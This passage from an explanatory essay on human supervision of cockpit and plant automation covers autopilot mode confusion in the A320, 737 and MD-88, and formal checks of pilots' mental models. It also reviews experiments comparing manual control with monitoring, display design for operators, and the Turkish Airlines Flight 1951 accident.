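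Leveson adds a condition involving the flight directors, which show each pilot how to steer to stay on the programmed path. The pilot flying had switched his off and assumed that his colleague would do the same. With both off, the autothrottle would have controlled the speed, as recommended for an approach. But the other pilot left his on, and each pilot could see the status of only his own. Even a pilot who knew every rule in the system could have predicted its behavior wrongly, because he didn't know that the other flight director was still on.

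Both accounts are second-hand. Sarter and Woods cite a June 1990 news article in *Aviation Week & Space Technology*, and Leveson's description of the mode logic follows theirs closely. Sarter and Woods state as fact that the selection during altitude acquisition contributed to the accident, while Leveson, writing later, treats it as a suspicion. Both infer that the pilot "must not have been aware" that he was within 200 feet of the earlier target. That is a reasonable guess, since he then selected a lower altitude, but a flight recorder could not confirm what he knew.

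### From wrong actions to missing ones

Mode errors in older automation were usually what psychologists call errors of commission, meaning they had no effect until the person did something. People tend to check that a button press worked, and simple systems showed the result quickly, so people caught most of these errors before they did harm.

Newer automation can change mode by itself and carry out long sequences without further input, so supervisors can now make errors of omission by failing to intervene. When this happens, they have not just taken an action whose result they would naturally check, and the consequences may take a long time to appear. Sometimes they need to notice that something has not happened. Leveson reports that the pilots in the 2009 Turkish Airlines accident at Amsterdam did not notice the absence of a critical mode change.

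The A320 accidents involved errors of both types. Entering "33" was an error of commission, and failing to notice the steep descent was an error of omission. At Bangalore, selecting a lower altitude while descending to land was ordinary, but the crew needed to notice that the engines were idling and add power.

### What twenty pilots could predict

Accidents reveal gaps in what a few people knew, but not how common those gaps are. Sarter and Woods collected airline pilots' accounts of times when automation had surprised them, and watched other pilots train for their first highly automated aircraft. They then built a simulated flight around the problems they had found.

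Twenty airline pilots each made a simulated flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had flown the type in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this kind. The other six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as copilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did. At quiet moments, the researchers asked the pilots what the automation would do next or how they would handle an event that could not be simulated.

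Fewer than six of the pilots had difficulty with the routine tasks of changing the route, setting up a holding pattern or installing an instrument approach. The pilots did much worse on questions about how the modes worked and when they changed.

| What the pilot had to know | Correct, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| How to abort a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 4 |
| The two main mode indications during the takeoff roll | 5 |
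| The altitude at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave approach mode once it has captured the landing beams | 3 |
| What happens if the chosen rate of climb is too high for a safe airspeed | 9 |

The takeoff question was the most obviously relevant to safety. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle on this aircraft drives the throttles to takeoff power, and if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they advance again. Sixteen pilots described an abort without mentioning the disconnection. Three of them realised what they had left out when the researchers asked directly. One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen if the autothrottle stayed connected.

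The question about climb rate tested whether pilots knew about an indirect mode change. If the pilot asks for too steep a climb, the automation switches to another climb mode to protect the airspeed. None of the six trainees knew this, and five of the 14 experienced pilots didn't either.

Pilots need to be able to leave approach mode if air traffic control orders a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots knew no way to do this, and seven more suggested one method that worked and at least one that did not. (Elsewhere the same report gives the number who suggested an ineffective method as 14.) Six thought they could leave the mode by pressing the approach button again, the way many ordinary switches work.

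The pilots also made errors during the flight. On 11 occasions, nine of them involving trainees, a pilot entered a new target without engaging a mode to pursue it and was surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Eight of the 20 pilots engaged approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude, which the system required, and were surprised when the aircraft did not start down. When the simulator cut the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display where the indications had vanished. The researchers did not time them or count how many were slow.

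These results provide little evidence of how often pilots are confused on an ordinary flight, since the researchers chose situations they expected to cause trouble. Several scores also come from answers to questions, and a pilot who can't remember the altitude at which a mode becomes available may still respond properly when it appears on the display. Some pilots argued afterwards that they could have aborted the takeoff by holding the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not expect the throttles to advance has no reason to hold them.

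The study is better evidence that experience in service leaves gaps in pilots' knowledge. Experienced pilots clearly outperformed the trainees on only three of the tasks, though they also forgot to engage a mode much less often. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots rely on a few familiar methods, so they seldom meet the situations that would expose what they don't know. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Surveys would miss such gaps because people cannot report what they are unaware of.

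### Finding a mismatch on paper

Designers can look for some of these problems before anyone uses the system. They describe both the controller and the user's model of it as state machines, which are lists of modes with rules for moving between them, and define what it means for the two to agree. A computer then applies the same events to both and checks every reachable combination of modes for a disagreement. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann used this approach to study an autopilot, and Rushby showed how to do it with existing software for checking computer hardware and communication protocols.

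A much simplified version of the Bangalore logic has three modes. In ordinary descent, the engines help to control speed; in acquisition, the aircraft is levelling off near its target altitude; and in open descent, the engines are idle. Three events can occur: the aircraft comes within 200 feet of its target, the pilot selects a lower altitude, or the pilot pulls the altitude knob. This version leaves out expedite mode and the flight directors, and the search stops once the aircraft is in open descent.

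The user's model is simpler still, since this pilot believes that only pulling the knob starts open descent. The two descriptions agree if the pilot believes the aircraft is in open descent exactly when it is. Both start in ordinary descent, and the search covers six cases.

| Mode before | Event | Mode after | Pilot believes | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descent | Within 200 feet of target | Acquisition | Not open descent | Yes |
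| Descent | Selects lower altitude | Descent | Not open descent | Yes |
| Descent | Pulls knob | Open descent | Open descent | Yes |
| Acquisition | Within 200 feet of target | Acquisition | Not open descent | Yes |
| Acquisition | Selects lower altitude | Open descent | Not open descent | **No** |
| Acquisition | Pulls knob | Open descent | Open descent | Yes |

The search finds one disagreement and the steps that lead to it. The aircraft nears its target, and then the pilot selects a lower altitude.

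A designer could change the machine so that selecting a lower altitude during acquisition returns it to ordinary descent. All six cases would then agree. If pilots were taught the exception instead, they would have to keep track of three modes rather than two and know whether the aircraft is within 200 feet of a number they entered earlier. Rushby suggests measuring the load on the operator by the size of the simplest adequate user's model.

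Teaching the exception would not be enough once the model includes the flight directors. Suppose open descent starts only if at least one flight director is on. A pilot who knows every rule but wrongly believes both are off will predict ordinary descent and get open descent. To prevent this mismatch, designers would have to show the pilot the status of both flight directors or stop the mode from depending on them.

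### When a repair creates another surprise

Rushby worked through an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. The captain of a simulated MD-88 airliner had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. He set that altitude, which armed the "capture", the function that stops the climb there. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot went into a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb with nothing armed to end it. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft flew through 5,000 feet. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The capture had armed, so he was also wrong about why the aircraft kept climbing.

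The one rule of interest in Rushby's version of the user's model was that once a pilot arms the capture, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The program found the captain's sequence in about a quarter of a second.

Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the same problem by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft had reached its altitude and switched to holding it. When Rushby put this repair into his model, the program found a new disagreement. If a pilot told the aircraft to hold its present altitude partway through the climb, the machine would now cancel the capture, while the pilot would believe it was still armed. He repaired that as well, and the program found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling off would believe that the capture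 was cancelled, although the aircraft would level off anyway. After one more change, the program checked all seven states that the system could reach and found no disagreement. (Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other goals of the design.)

Rushby says he does not know whether his description matches the real autopilot. He offers it to demonstrate the method, and the chain of repairs does so more persuasively than the first discovery because analysts already knew about the original fault.

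The main weakness of the method is that somebody has to supply the user's model, and nobody can observe a pilot's model directly. Rushby proposes using plausible models, based on training materials or suggested by human factors specialists. These work well enough for finding problems, because behavior that would surprise a reasonable pilot deserves attention even if it would not surprise every pilot. But a search that finds no disagreement shows only that the design won't surprise users who think like the one in the model. If the designers had given the Bangalore sketch a pilot who knew the acquisition rule, the search would have found nothing.

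Knowledge that people have but do not use is particularly hard to account for. In the 737 study, three pilots could explain how the autothrottle worked during takeoff but had not applied this knowledge when describing how to abort. A user's model based on their explanations would have predicted that they would disconnect the autothrottle. Rushby acknowledges that his approach does not cover trouble recalling the right model or excessive demands on attention. The approach also needs written rules for the machine, which a controller trained on data may not have.

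Leveson's group starts from the design instead of a particular user. According to Rushby, the group had a growing list of about 15 design features known to cause mode errors, including indirect mode changes, and analysts looked for these in a formal description of the system. *System Theoretic Process Analysis for Identification of Sources of Mode Confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) applies Leveson's hazard analysis method to the problem. With a list, analysts don't have to guess what users believe, but they can only look for features that have caused trouble before.

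### Rules for the control logic, and what they cost

A supervisor can predict the controller only if its rules are learnable. In practice, a fairly small user's model must be enough to track everything that affects the supervisor's decisions. The controller can be more complicated inside, as long as the extra detail never changes the outcome in a way that matters to the supervisor. The MD-88's levelling-off mode would have been harmless if the capture had behaved as the captain expected.

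The rules should also be consistent, so that an action has the same effect whenever the situation looks the same to the supervisor. If the effect has to vary, it should vary for a reason the supervisor knows or can easily see. The A320's 200-foot band did not meet this standard for a pilot who had stopped thinking about his earlier target.

Designers should keep indirect mode changes few and examine the rest closely. Leveson says that accidents happen most often during transitions between modes, particularly between normal and abnormal ones, and asks for stricter design constraints on those transitions. For the "33" problem, she suggests that designers could separate the horizontal and vertical modes, or require pilots to enter "3.3" for an angle and "3,300" for a speed. They could also make each entry mean the same thing in every mode, though she expects objections to that. At a minimum,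 she wants the system to display any mode that affects how it interprets an entry.

The machine could also question or refuse suspicious commands. Sarter and Woods think this would be difficult, because the machine would need information about what the user intended and what the situation required. Without it, the machine would have to question almost every action and would interrupt people when they were busiest. Sarter and Woods also doubt the value of requiring every crew member to agree to every input, since automation is supposed to reduce the crew's work. That rule might have exposed the mismatch between the flight directors at Bangalore, but it would also have given both pilots more to do on every approach.

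Removing modes is the most direct remedy, but it has drawbacks. Leveson thinks that calling for fewer or simpler modes in general is probably unrealistic, because simplification often sacrifices precision or efficiency, and different customers want different functions. Some indirect mode changes also protect people. For example, the 737's automation abandons an excessive rate of climb requested by the pilot, which could otherwise lead to a loss of airspeed. Leveson's more practical target is needless complexity, which designers can remove without giving up any capability. They then have to weigh the benefit of each remaining mode against the errors it makes more likely. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, say that flexibility gives the supervisor more to know and more to monitor.

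The 737 study shows pilots making good use of a choice of modes. For a climb to 5,000 feet, 11 of the 14 experienced pilots chose a simple mode on the main control panel, which let them keep their heads up near the ground. For an unplanned descent at 29,000 feet, 11 of the 14 preferred to program the flight management computer, because they had time and found it easier to keep track of the modes that way. All six trainees used the simple mode for the climb, and five used it again for the descent. The study did not compare different designs, so it cannot show how many modes are too many.

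## What watching without acting does to knowledge of the process

A supervisor who always knows which mode is active can still lose track of the aircraft or the plant. Human factors researchers call such supervisors "out of the loop", meaning that they have lost touch with the process because they no longer act on it. Bainbridge explained why this should happen to anyone who only monitors. Some steps of her explanation can be tested by experiment, and psychologists had begun testing one before she wrote, by comparing people who controlled a process with people who watched an autopilot control it.

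### Bainbridge's argument

According to Bainbridge, operators who learn to control a plant without formal training have ideas about how it might behave, and use them to generate strategies to try. She holds that this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback about whether it works. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute, because people will not understand or remember much of it. Knowledge they already have also becomes harder to retrieve if they rarely use it. Her example is a subject the reader passed an exam in at school and has not thought about since.

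Operators also form their mental picture of the plant's current state by working on it. Those who run a plant by hand may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from a computer doesn't have time to do this.

Automation removes most of the operator's chances to learn, because the computer makes the decisions and the operator has nothing to try out. Watching the displays might keep the operator informed, but only briefly. In the vigilance studies that Bainbridge relies on, even highly motivated people stopped watching effectively after about half an hour when very little happened. Managers may try to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

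An out-of-practice operator usually has to take over when something is wrong with the process, so the ordinary actions may not work and the plant's response may be hard to interpret. If the level in a tank starts to swing after the operator adjusts the valve, the cause could be a fault in the plant or a badly judged correction. Bainbridge describes this as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do.

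She makes an exception where alarms are frequent, because operators then get plenty of experience controlling the plant and thinking about it. If she is right, the problem should be worst where the automation is most reliable.

She says less about why people could not learn by watching. A supervisor could look at the tank's display, predict the level in ten minutes and then check the prediction, which gives some feedback without touching a valve. Experiments could test whether this teaches as much as controlling does, at least for a simple process.

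### Steering a cursor or watching it move

Wickens and Kessel (1977) made the comparison with five students in basic flight training. In some trials, the students used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while a random disturbance pushed the cursor around. In others, they watched an autopilot do the tracking, adjusted for each student to track about as well as that student did. The study appeared in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, a University of Illinois report that became a journal article in 1979.

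The students also had to notice when the joystick's effect on the cursor changed. In outline, the effect was:

cursor speed = (1 − *a*) × stick position + *a* × running total of stick position

Normally *a* was 0.3, so the cursor's speed depended largely on the stick's current position. In a simulated failure, *a* jumped to 0.9. Earlier stick positions then had much more influence, which made the cursor sluggish and hard to stop. Students pressed a trigger when they noticed the change. If they didn't press it within six seconds, the program restored the normal setting and counted a miss.

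All five students responded faster when they were steering, but they missed more failures. With no other task to do, they caught an average of 48 per cent of failures while steering and 69 per cent while watching, and gave slightly fewer false alarms while steering. Wickens and Kessel combined hits and false alarms into a single accuracy score. They judged steering to be considerably faster and only slightly less accurate, and concluded that it was better overall. Another possible explanation is that the students gave up some accuracy for speed.

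Because each student did both tasks, what they learned by steering could also have helped them watch. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, separated the two tasks by dividing eighteen people into three groups. *The Internal Model*, a conference paper by the same researchers that appears to report the same experiment, gives more detail. Each group spent three days on one task, then three more days on either the same task or the other one.

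| First three days | Next three days | Detection of failures in the second period |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Watching | Better than people watching for the first time |
| Watching | Steering | No lasting advantage over people steering for the first time |
| Watching | Watching | No better than people watching for the first time |

With separate groups, steering produced both faster and more accurate detection. Kessel and Wickens compared the groups on a combined score:

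score = 10 × accuracy − response time in seconds

The score counts an improvement of 0.1 in accuracy, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection, as much as responding a second sooner. Kessel and Wickens call these units somewhat arbitrary. On this score, the steerers' lead over the watchers was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment, because the watchers did about as well as before and the steerers did much better. Kessel and Wickens suggest that the students who alternated between tasks had learned to rely on their eyes while watching, and kept doing so when they steered.

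Three days of steering a cursor made people better at watching, while three days of watching gave them no measurable advantage in later watching and only a brief one in later steering. This result is the most relevant to the argument of Bainbridge, who reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The experiment reproduced that situation on a small scale.

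The evidence for transfer is weaker than the table may suggest. The study split eighteen people into three groups, so each comparison involved only about a dozen. The significant result came from comparing former steerers with first-time watchers, who had spent less time with the equipment. Kessel and Wickens argue that familiarity cannot explain the gain, because the group that watched for all six days did not improve in the same way. But in groups this small, a modest benefit from watching could easily have gone undetected.

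The former steerers also improved over the two test days they spent watching. This result doesn't support Leveson's statement that simply observing will degrade supervisory skills, though two days is too short to test it. The experiment does suggest that watching is a poor way to acquire knowledge of a process in the first place.

### A better model or the feel of the stick

Wickens and Kessel had two explanations for the steerers' advantage. One is that steering gives people a better model of the process. To detect a failure, a person needs to know how the process normally behaves, including how much it varies, and needs information about how it is behaving now. For a single reading, the idea is roughly:

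strength of the evidence = (reading − expected reading) / usual variation

Suppose a supervisor who has run the water tank by hand knows that the inflow is normally 4 litres a minute, give or take 0.2. A reading of 5 then differs from normal by five times the usual variation. Somebody who thinks the inflow normally varies by a litre either way would see little unusual in the same reading.

People who steer should have a more precise idea of what is normal than people who only watch, because they know their own commands and can compare them with the response. A watcher sees the cursor move but cannot easily tell whether the autopilot or the disturbance moved it, which may be why predicting and checking is not enough.

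The other explanation is that people who steer can feel what their hand is doing. After a failure, they have to move the stick differently to keep the cursor on the target, and they may notice this before they see anything wrong. Wickens and Kessel found some evidence for this. The students' hand movements sped up before they pressed the trigger, and faster movement went with quicker detection. The students also made many of their detections in an early burst when steering, but at a more even rate when watching.

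Wickens and Kessel attribute the early burst to what steerers feel in their hands, which helps for only a second or two. Once steerers adapt their movements, the error on the screen also shrinks. A steerer who misses the first signal may therefore overlook the failure entirely, which would fit the lower hit rate in the first experiment. Wickens and Kessel add that a person's idea of normal behaviour may shift if the new behaviour lasts long enough. In the same way, a supervisor could come to accept the rising inflow of a slowly leaking tank as normal.

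They favoured the feel of the hand as the explanation in their first experiment. The later finding of transfer is better evidence for the model, because people who had steered earlier still did better when they were only watching. But they may have learned something narrower than a model of the process, perhaps what to look for. According to the 1982 paper, people with manual experience relied on different perceptual cues when they watched than people without it. Earlier learning also does not explain the whole difference, because steering still produced better detection among people who had first trained on the other task.

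*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes an experiment in which Kessel and Wickens changed the feel of the joystick directly. They compared a joystick with 520 grams of resistance to one with none. They expected people to detect fewer failures without the resistance, but this did not happen. The result is evidence against the stick's resistance as the source of the advantage. It does not rule out feel altogether, because people can sense their hand's position and movement without resistance.

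### Pilots who did better by watching

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found the opposite with professional pilots. Fifteen of them landed a simulator with no view of the runway. Depending on the trial, the autopilot controlled the aircraft's lateral movement, longitudinal movement, both or neither. The pilots detected failures significantly faster in an axis the autopilot was flying than in one they were flying themselves. According to Gawron, they also missed some failures in the axes they flew, but none in those they monitored.

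Ephrath and Curry separated the effect of workload from that of the pilot's role, and found that whether the pilot was flying or monitoring had the dominant effect. Ephrath had earlier attributed his results largely to workload, in a 1975 paper. Workload is an obvious explanation because landing an aircraft by hand in bad weather takes more effort than following a target with a cursor, and leaves less attention for noticing faults.

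The Illinois experiments also give reason to doubt that workload alone explains the difference in detection between steerers and watchers. In some trials, participants also had to keep an unstable cursor centred with their other hand. In the experiment with separate groups, this second task hurt the steerers' detection more than the watchers', but the steerers still did better overall.

Wickens and Kessel thought the type of failure mattered more. The failure they simulated changed how the cursor responded to the stick, so people had to change how they steered. In Ephrath's simulation, the failure gradually pushed the aircraft to one side. Pilots could correct for this as they would for a gust of wind, without changing technique, so the feel of the controls gave them little information about the fault. Someone watching the autopilot only had to notice that the aircraft was leaving its path.

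Pilots who were only monitoring also found some failures much easier to detect than others. In a 1968 experiment by Vreuls and colleagues, which Gawron also reviews, pilots watched an autopilot fly simulated approaches. They missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered the aircraft slowly off course. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect the first kind and 7.2 seconds to detect the second. The first kind may be harder to notice because the aircraft can stay on course for a while after the autopilot stops working.

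Researchers have proposed more general rules for when watching is better. *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* (Micalizzi, 1981) summarises a model by Curry and Ephrath, which predicts that a watcher will detect failures faster than the person steering if steering demands a lot of attention to the displays, if the person steering adapts slowly, or if the signs of failure are weak compared with the noise. William Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling helps when it provides direct clues to the failure and leaves enough attention to use them, and that otherwise it only adds work. Gawron finds this plausible. It fits both sets of results, but this is a weak test because Rouse devised it to reconcile findings already in print.

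### Icing, an engine failure and twenty airline pilots

The autopilot in the Illinois experiments did not adapt when the process changed, so the error grew on the screen. An autopilot in service may compensate for a fault and mask it, which should make the fault harder for the watcher to detect. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with twenty professional pilots at Delft University of Technology.

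Each pilot flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type that nearly all of them had flown but only one still flew. In one scenario, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. In another, ice built up and made the aircraft pitch upwards. The pilots met each problem once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on. They believed they were judging how realistic the simulator was, and flights with other problems or none made the test scenarios harder to recognise.

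| | Flying by hand | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to detect the engine failure | 20.8 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Average time to detect the icing | 69.8 seconds | 77.7 seconds |
| Pilots who noticed the icing only as the aircraft stalled | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

For the engine failure, it made practically no difference whether the pilot or the autopilot was flying, but the pilots used different clues. With the autopilot on, 13 of them first noticed a falling reading on an engine gauge. When flying by hand, 13 first noticed the aircraft rolling or turning. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think that the autopilot freed pilots to look at their instruments more. The pilots were also still partly in the loop, because they had to work the throttles, and five of them first noticed the loss of speed.

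No gauge showed the effect of the ice. The only early sign was the control column moving forward as the autopilot pushed the nose back down. Pilots flying by hand detected the problem about eight seconds sooner on average, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058) and that van den Eijkel and colleagues call marginally significant. The result is in the direction Bainbridge would expect, but it is weak evidence by itself.

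Where the pilots kept their hands made a clearer difference. With the autopilot on, 13 pilots kept their hands on the column, and they detected the icing an average of 23 seconds earlier than the other seven. Only two of the 13 failed to notice it until the stall, compared with six of the seven. This suggests that a watcher can benefit from feeling what the automation is doing. But the pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may have been more careful monitors. Gilbert and colleagues controlled when people felt the joystick and found no significant advantage over the screen alone, though nothing failed in their task.

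The two pilots who flew by hand into the stall are harder to fit into Bainbridge's argument, because they were controlling the aircraft and getting constant feedback. Van den Eijkel and colleagues suggest that they had been correcting for the ice without being aware of it. Barshi and colleagues suggest something similar about the captain of Lion Air Flight 610. A person, like an autopilot, can compensate for a fault so smoothly that it goes unnoticed.

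Some pilots also noticed a problem without identifying its cause, so they learned that their model of the aircraft was wrong but not what was wrong with it. All the pilots correctly identified the engine failure, but only six suggested ice as the cause of the other problem. Others thought that the trim had run away, the elevator had jammed or the cargo had shifted.

### From the joystick to the control room

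Whether manual control would give plant operators the same benefit may depend on which explanation of the Illinois results is right. If steering helped by improving people's model of the process, the benefit could carry over to a control room. There is no reason to expect this if steering helped mainly through the hand, because an operator may take manual control of a tank by typing in a flow, with nothing to feel. The transfer from steering to watching makes a benefit in the control room more likely, but it came from a few days with a cursor that responded within seconds, while a chemical process may take hours to respond.

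The cursor experiments also left out the long wait between failures. In the experiment with separate groups, a failure occurred about every 30 seconds, and participants knew that their task was to find it. Bainbridge was concerned with operators who see almost nothing happen from one day to the next. An experiment could show that watchers know the process well and still reveal little about whether they would be looking at the right display when a failure occurred.

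Parasuraman, Molloy and colleagues came closer to that problem in work reported in a 1996 chapter, which Gawron summarises. People tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while either checking the state of an engine themselves or monitoring an automated system that did so. They detected 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they did the checking, but fewer than 40 per cent when they monitored the automation. Pilots detected fewer than 60 per cent. In another of their experiments, people caught fewer of the automation's failures when it was more reliable, as Bainbridge's argument predicts.

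These results are good evidence about attention but weaker evidence about knowledge, since someone who understands engines well can still miss a malfunction while looking at the fuel display. In a later experiment by Wickens and Kessel, from 1980, mental arithmetic made watchers worse at detecting failures, but a second tracking task did not. For people who were steering, the second tracking task impaired detection instead. A supervisor who uses the time freed by automation to plan or calculate may therefore be a worse monitor than one who has nothing else to think about.

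Kerstholt and Passenier's experiment (again in Gawron's account) is the closest of these to Bainbridge's claim about knowledge. They gave 30 maritime students help with diagnosing faults on a ship. One system required the students to enter values from the affected subsystems, while the other made the diagnosis automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students with the automatic system took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed the help, the students who had entered the values approached problems in a more structured way.

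Those students had taken part in the reasoning, though they had controlled no more than the others. This fits Bainbridge's view that operators form their picture of a plant by making predictions and decisions, and it suggests that the mental work may matter more than operating the controls. However, Gawron does not report how large the differences were, and a structured approach to problems is only an indirect sign of what someone knows about a ship.

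The evidence that people build a better model of a process by controlling it than by watching it is strongest for beginners learning a simple system. In the experiments with pilots, whether controlling helped experienced people notice a fault depended on where the signs of the fault appeared and how busy the person was. None of these experiments followed experienced operators through months of monitoring to see whether their understanding of a familiar plant decayed. To test that, researchers would have to measure what operators can predict about the plant's behaviour, as well as how quickly they press a button when it changes.

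## Displays that inform both models

Someone who only watches a process can learn no more about it than the displays reveal. In the Delft simulator, no gauge showed the effect of the ice, and the pilots were slow to notice it. Designers can't put everything on the screen, but they can use the contents of the two models as a list to choose from.

### What to show

Leveson wants automation to display its internal state, including that of its sensors and actuators, along with its control actions, its assumptions about the process and any anomalies. A supervisor who wants to know what it will do next, as Wiener's pilots did, also needs to see armed modes, the next intended action and how much authority the controller has left. Two hours into the water tank's slow leak, a full display might look like this:

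| Item | Display at hour 2 |
|---|---|
| **Process** | |
| State | Level 1.00 m, inflow 5 L/min, flow to plant 4 L/min |
| Trend | Level steady, inflow rising by 0.5 L/min every hour |
| Distance from limits | 0.10 m above the alarm level |
| Independent reading | Glass tube shows 1.00 m |
| **Controller** | |
| Modes | Automatic active, nothing armed |
| Command | Inflow of 5 L/min |
| Assumption | Level is 1.00 m, from the level sensor |
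| Remaining authority | 3 L/min |
| Anomalies | None detected |
| Next action | Raise the inflow if the level reading falls |

Some items are more useful in combination. The remaining authority and the trend in the inflow together give the time until the controller can no longer hold the level:

time left = remaining authority / rate of increase = 3 / 0.5 = 6 hours

The entry "none detected" is accurate but easy to misread, because this controller has no test for leaks and would show the same entry during a leak. A list of the checks the controller runs would be more informative.

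The table has ten entries for one tank, so a plant with 200 tanks would have 2,000 entries. Leveson reports that operators often complain of having to search through too much data and combine items from different places. She recommends keeping everything needed for a single decision visible at once. She also prefers dials with marked limits to bare numbers, because people find it hard to see a trend in changing digits.

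Operators seem to want information about both models side by side. In a process-industry study by Swaanenburg and colleagues, summarised by Leveson, operators relied largely on displays that grouped several variables and gave the measured value, setpoint and valve position for each. The measured value describes the process, the setpoint shows the controller's goal, and the valve position shows its command. Operators found the computer's overview screens less useful for keeping up with changes.

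Seeing the commands may also discourage supervisors from intervening when they shouldn't. Leveson says they are less likely to interfere if they can see the automation making proper corrections, even large ones. She cites no experiment for this, and the joystick study described earlier found that showing people the command did not clearly improve accuracy.

A designer can use the matrix in *Representing human-automation challenges* (Andersson, 2014) to find what a display leaves out. The matrix sets out the physical process, the control system, the user interface and the knowledge the operator needs. The worked examples include a toaster, and Andersson also applied the matrix to a simulated paint factory and tried it with practitioners. Andersson claims only that it can help people gain an overview of a system.

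### Readings that bypass the automation

Most of the tank's display depends on one level sensor, so the supervisor needs the glass tube to check that sensor. Leveson's rule is that people cannot monitor automation using information that depends on that automation.

Leveson illustrates the rule with several incidents at NORAD, the North American air defence headquarters, in which a computer with bad data indicated that the United States was under nuclear attack. The staff could contact the warning satellites and radars directly, and they found that the sensors were working and had detected no missiles. She says that organisations are removing many such direct inputs because they mistakenly believe computer displays are enough.

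An independent reading also has to keep working during the fault it is meant to reveal. When an engine and its pylon came off the wing of a DC-10 airliner, they severed control cables and four hydraulic lines. The damage also disabled several warnings, including a stall warning light. Leveson thinks the crew might have saved the aircraft if they had known that the slats, which help the wing produce lift at low speed, had retracted and that a stall was near.

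Sometimes operators have to restore the readings themselves. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth) describes how operators at Fukushima used car batteries to run sensors after the 2011 tsunami cut all electrical power to several reactors. The glass tube on the tank needs no power. A second electronic sensor on the same cable as the first would add little protection against a power failure.

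### Signals that fail to appear

At one nuclear power plant, engineers replaced the analogue equipment that displayed alarms with a digital version. Somebody argued that the change needed no safety analysis because it was "like for like". The old screens went blank when the equipment failed, so the operators knew at once, but the new ones froze. According to Leveson, the operators did not immediately realise that the alarm system had stopped working, since a frozen screen looks much like a working one at a plant where nothing new has gone wrong.

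Machines easily detect a missing signal. A watchdog timer, for example, reacts when a regular pulse from another device fails to arrive. People are much worse at this, so Leveson wants designers to make the absence of an important signal noticeable. A clock on the alarm screen would help a little if the same program updated the alarms and the clock, though somebody would still have to notice that the clock had stopped.

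The crew of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 had to notice two missing signals. On 25 February 2009, their Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam with 135 people on board. The left-hand radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read minus 8 feet, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). The altimeter system did not register this as an error. The autothrottle used the reading and, as the aircraft descended from 2,000 feet, entered retard flare, a mode that normally closes the throttles below 27 feet, just before touchdown. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was correct, and kept the aircraft on the path to the runway by raising the nose as the speed fell.

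*Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), written for the Dutch investigators, divides the loss of speed into two periods. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft towards the runway late, leaving it too high, so the pilots needed to descend and slow down together. That takes idle power, so for the first 70 seconds the aircraft did what they wanted. During the next 30 seconds, the speed should have stopped falling and the autothrottle should have changed mode, but neither happened. To catch the problem from these signs, the pilots had to notice the absence of two expected changes.

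The mode display showed "RETARD", which the 737 uses for two different modes. In the mode the pilots would have expected, the autothrottle idles the engines during a descent and then protects the aircraft's speed. In retard flare, it keeps the engines at idle and pulls the throttles back if a pilot pushes them forward. The label matched what the crew wanted but didn't show what the autothrottle would do next. A label such as "idle until touchdown" would have shown that, and displaying beside it the height that the autothrottle was using would have shown the false assumption.

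The crew knew that the left altimeter was faulty and had discussed it. They were flying with the right autopilot, and Dekker argues that the manuals and training could have led them to believe that this isolated the automation from the fault. Those materials did not mention that the autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter whichever autopilot was on. The pilots had an independent height reading, but they did not know which altimeter the autothrottle used, even though the captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737.

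The Dutch Safety Board puts more weight on the signs the pilots could have seen. The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at a height of 750 feet. At 126 knots, the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash, and the display also showed that the nose was far too high. Nobody reacted until the control column shook at 460 feet to warn of a stall. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain then took over, and the autothrottle, which was still engaged, pulled them back. Full power came nine seconds after the warning, by which time the aircraft had stalled. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

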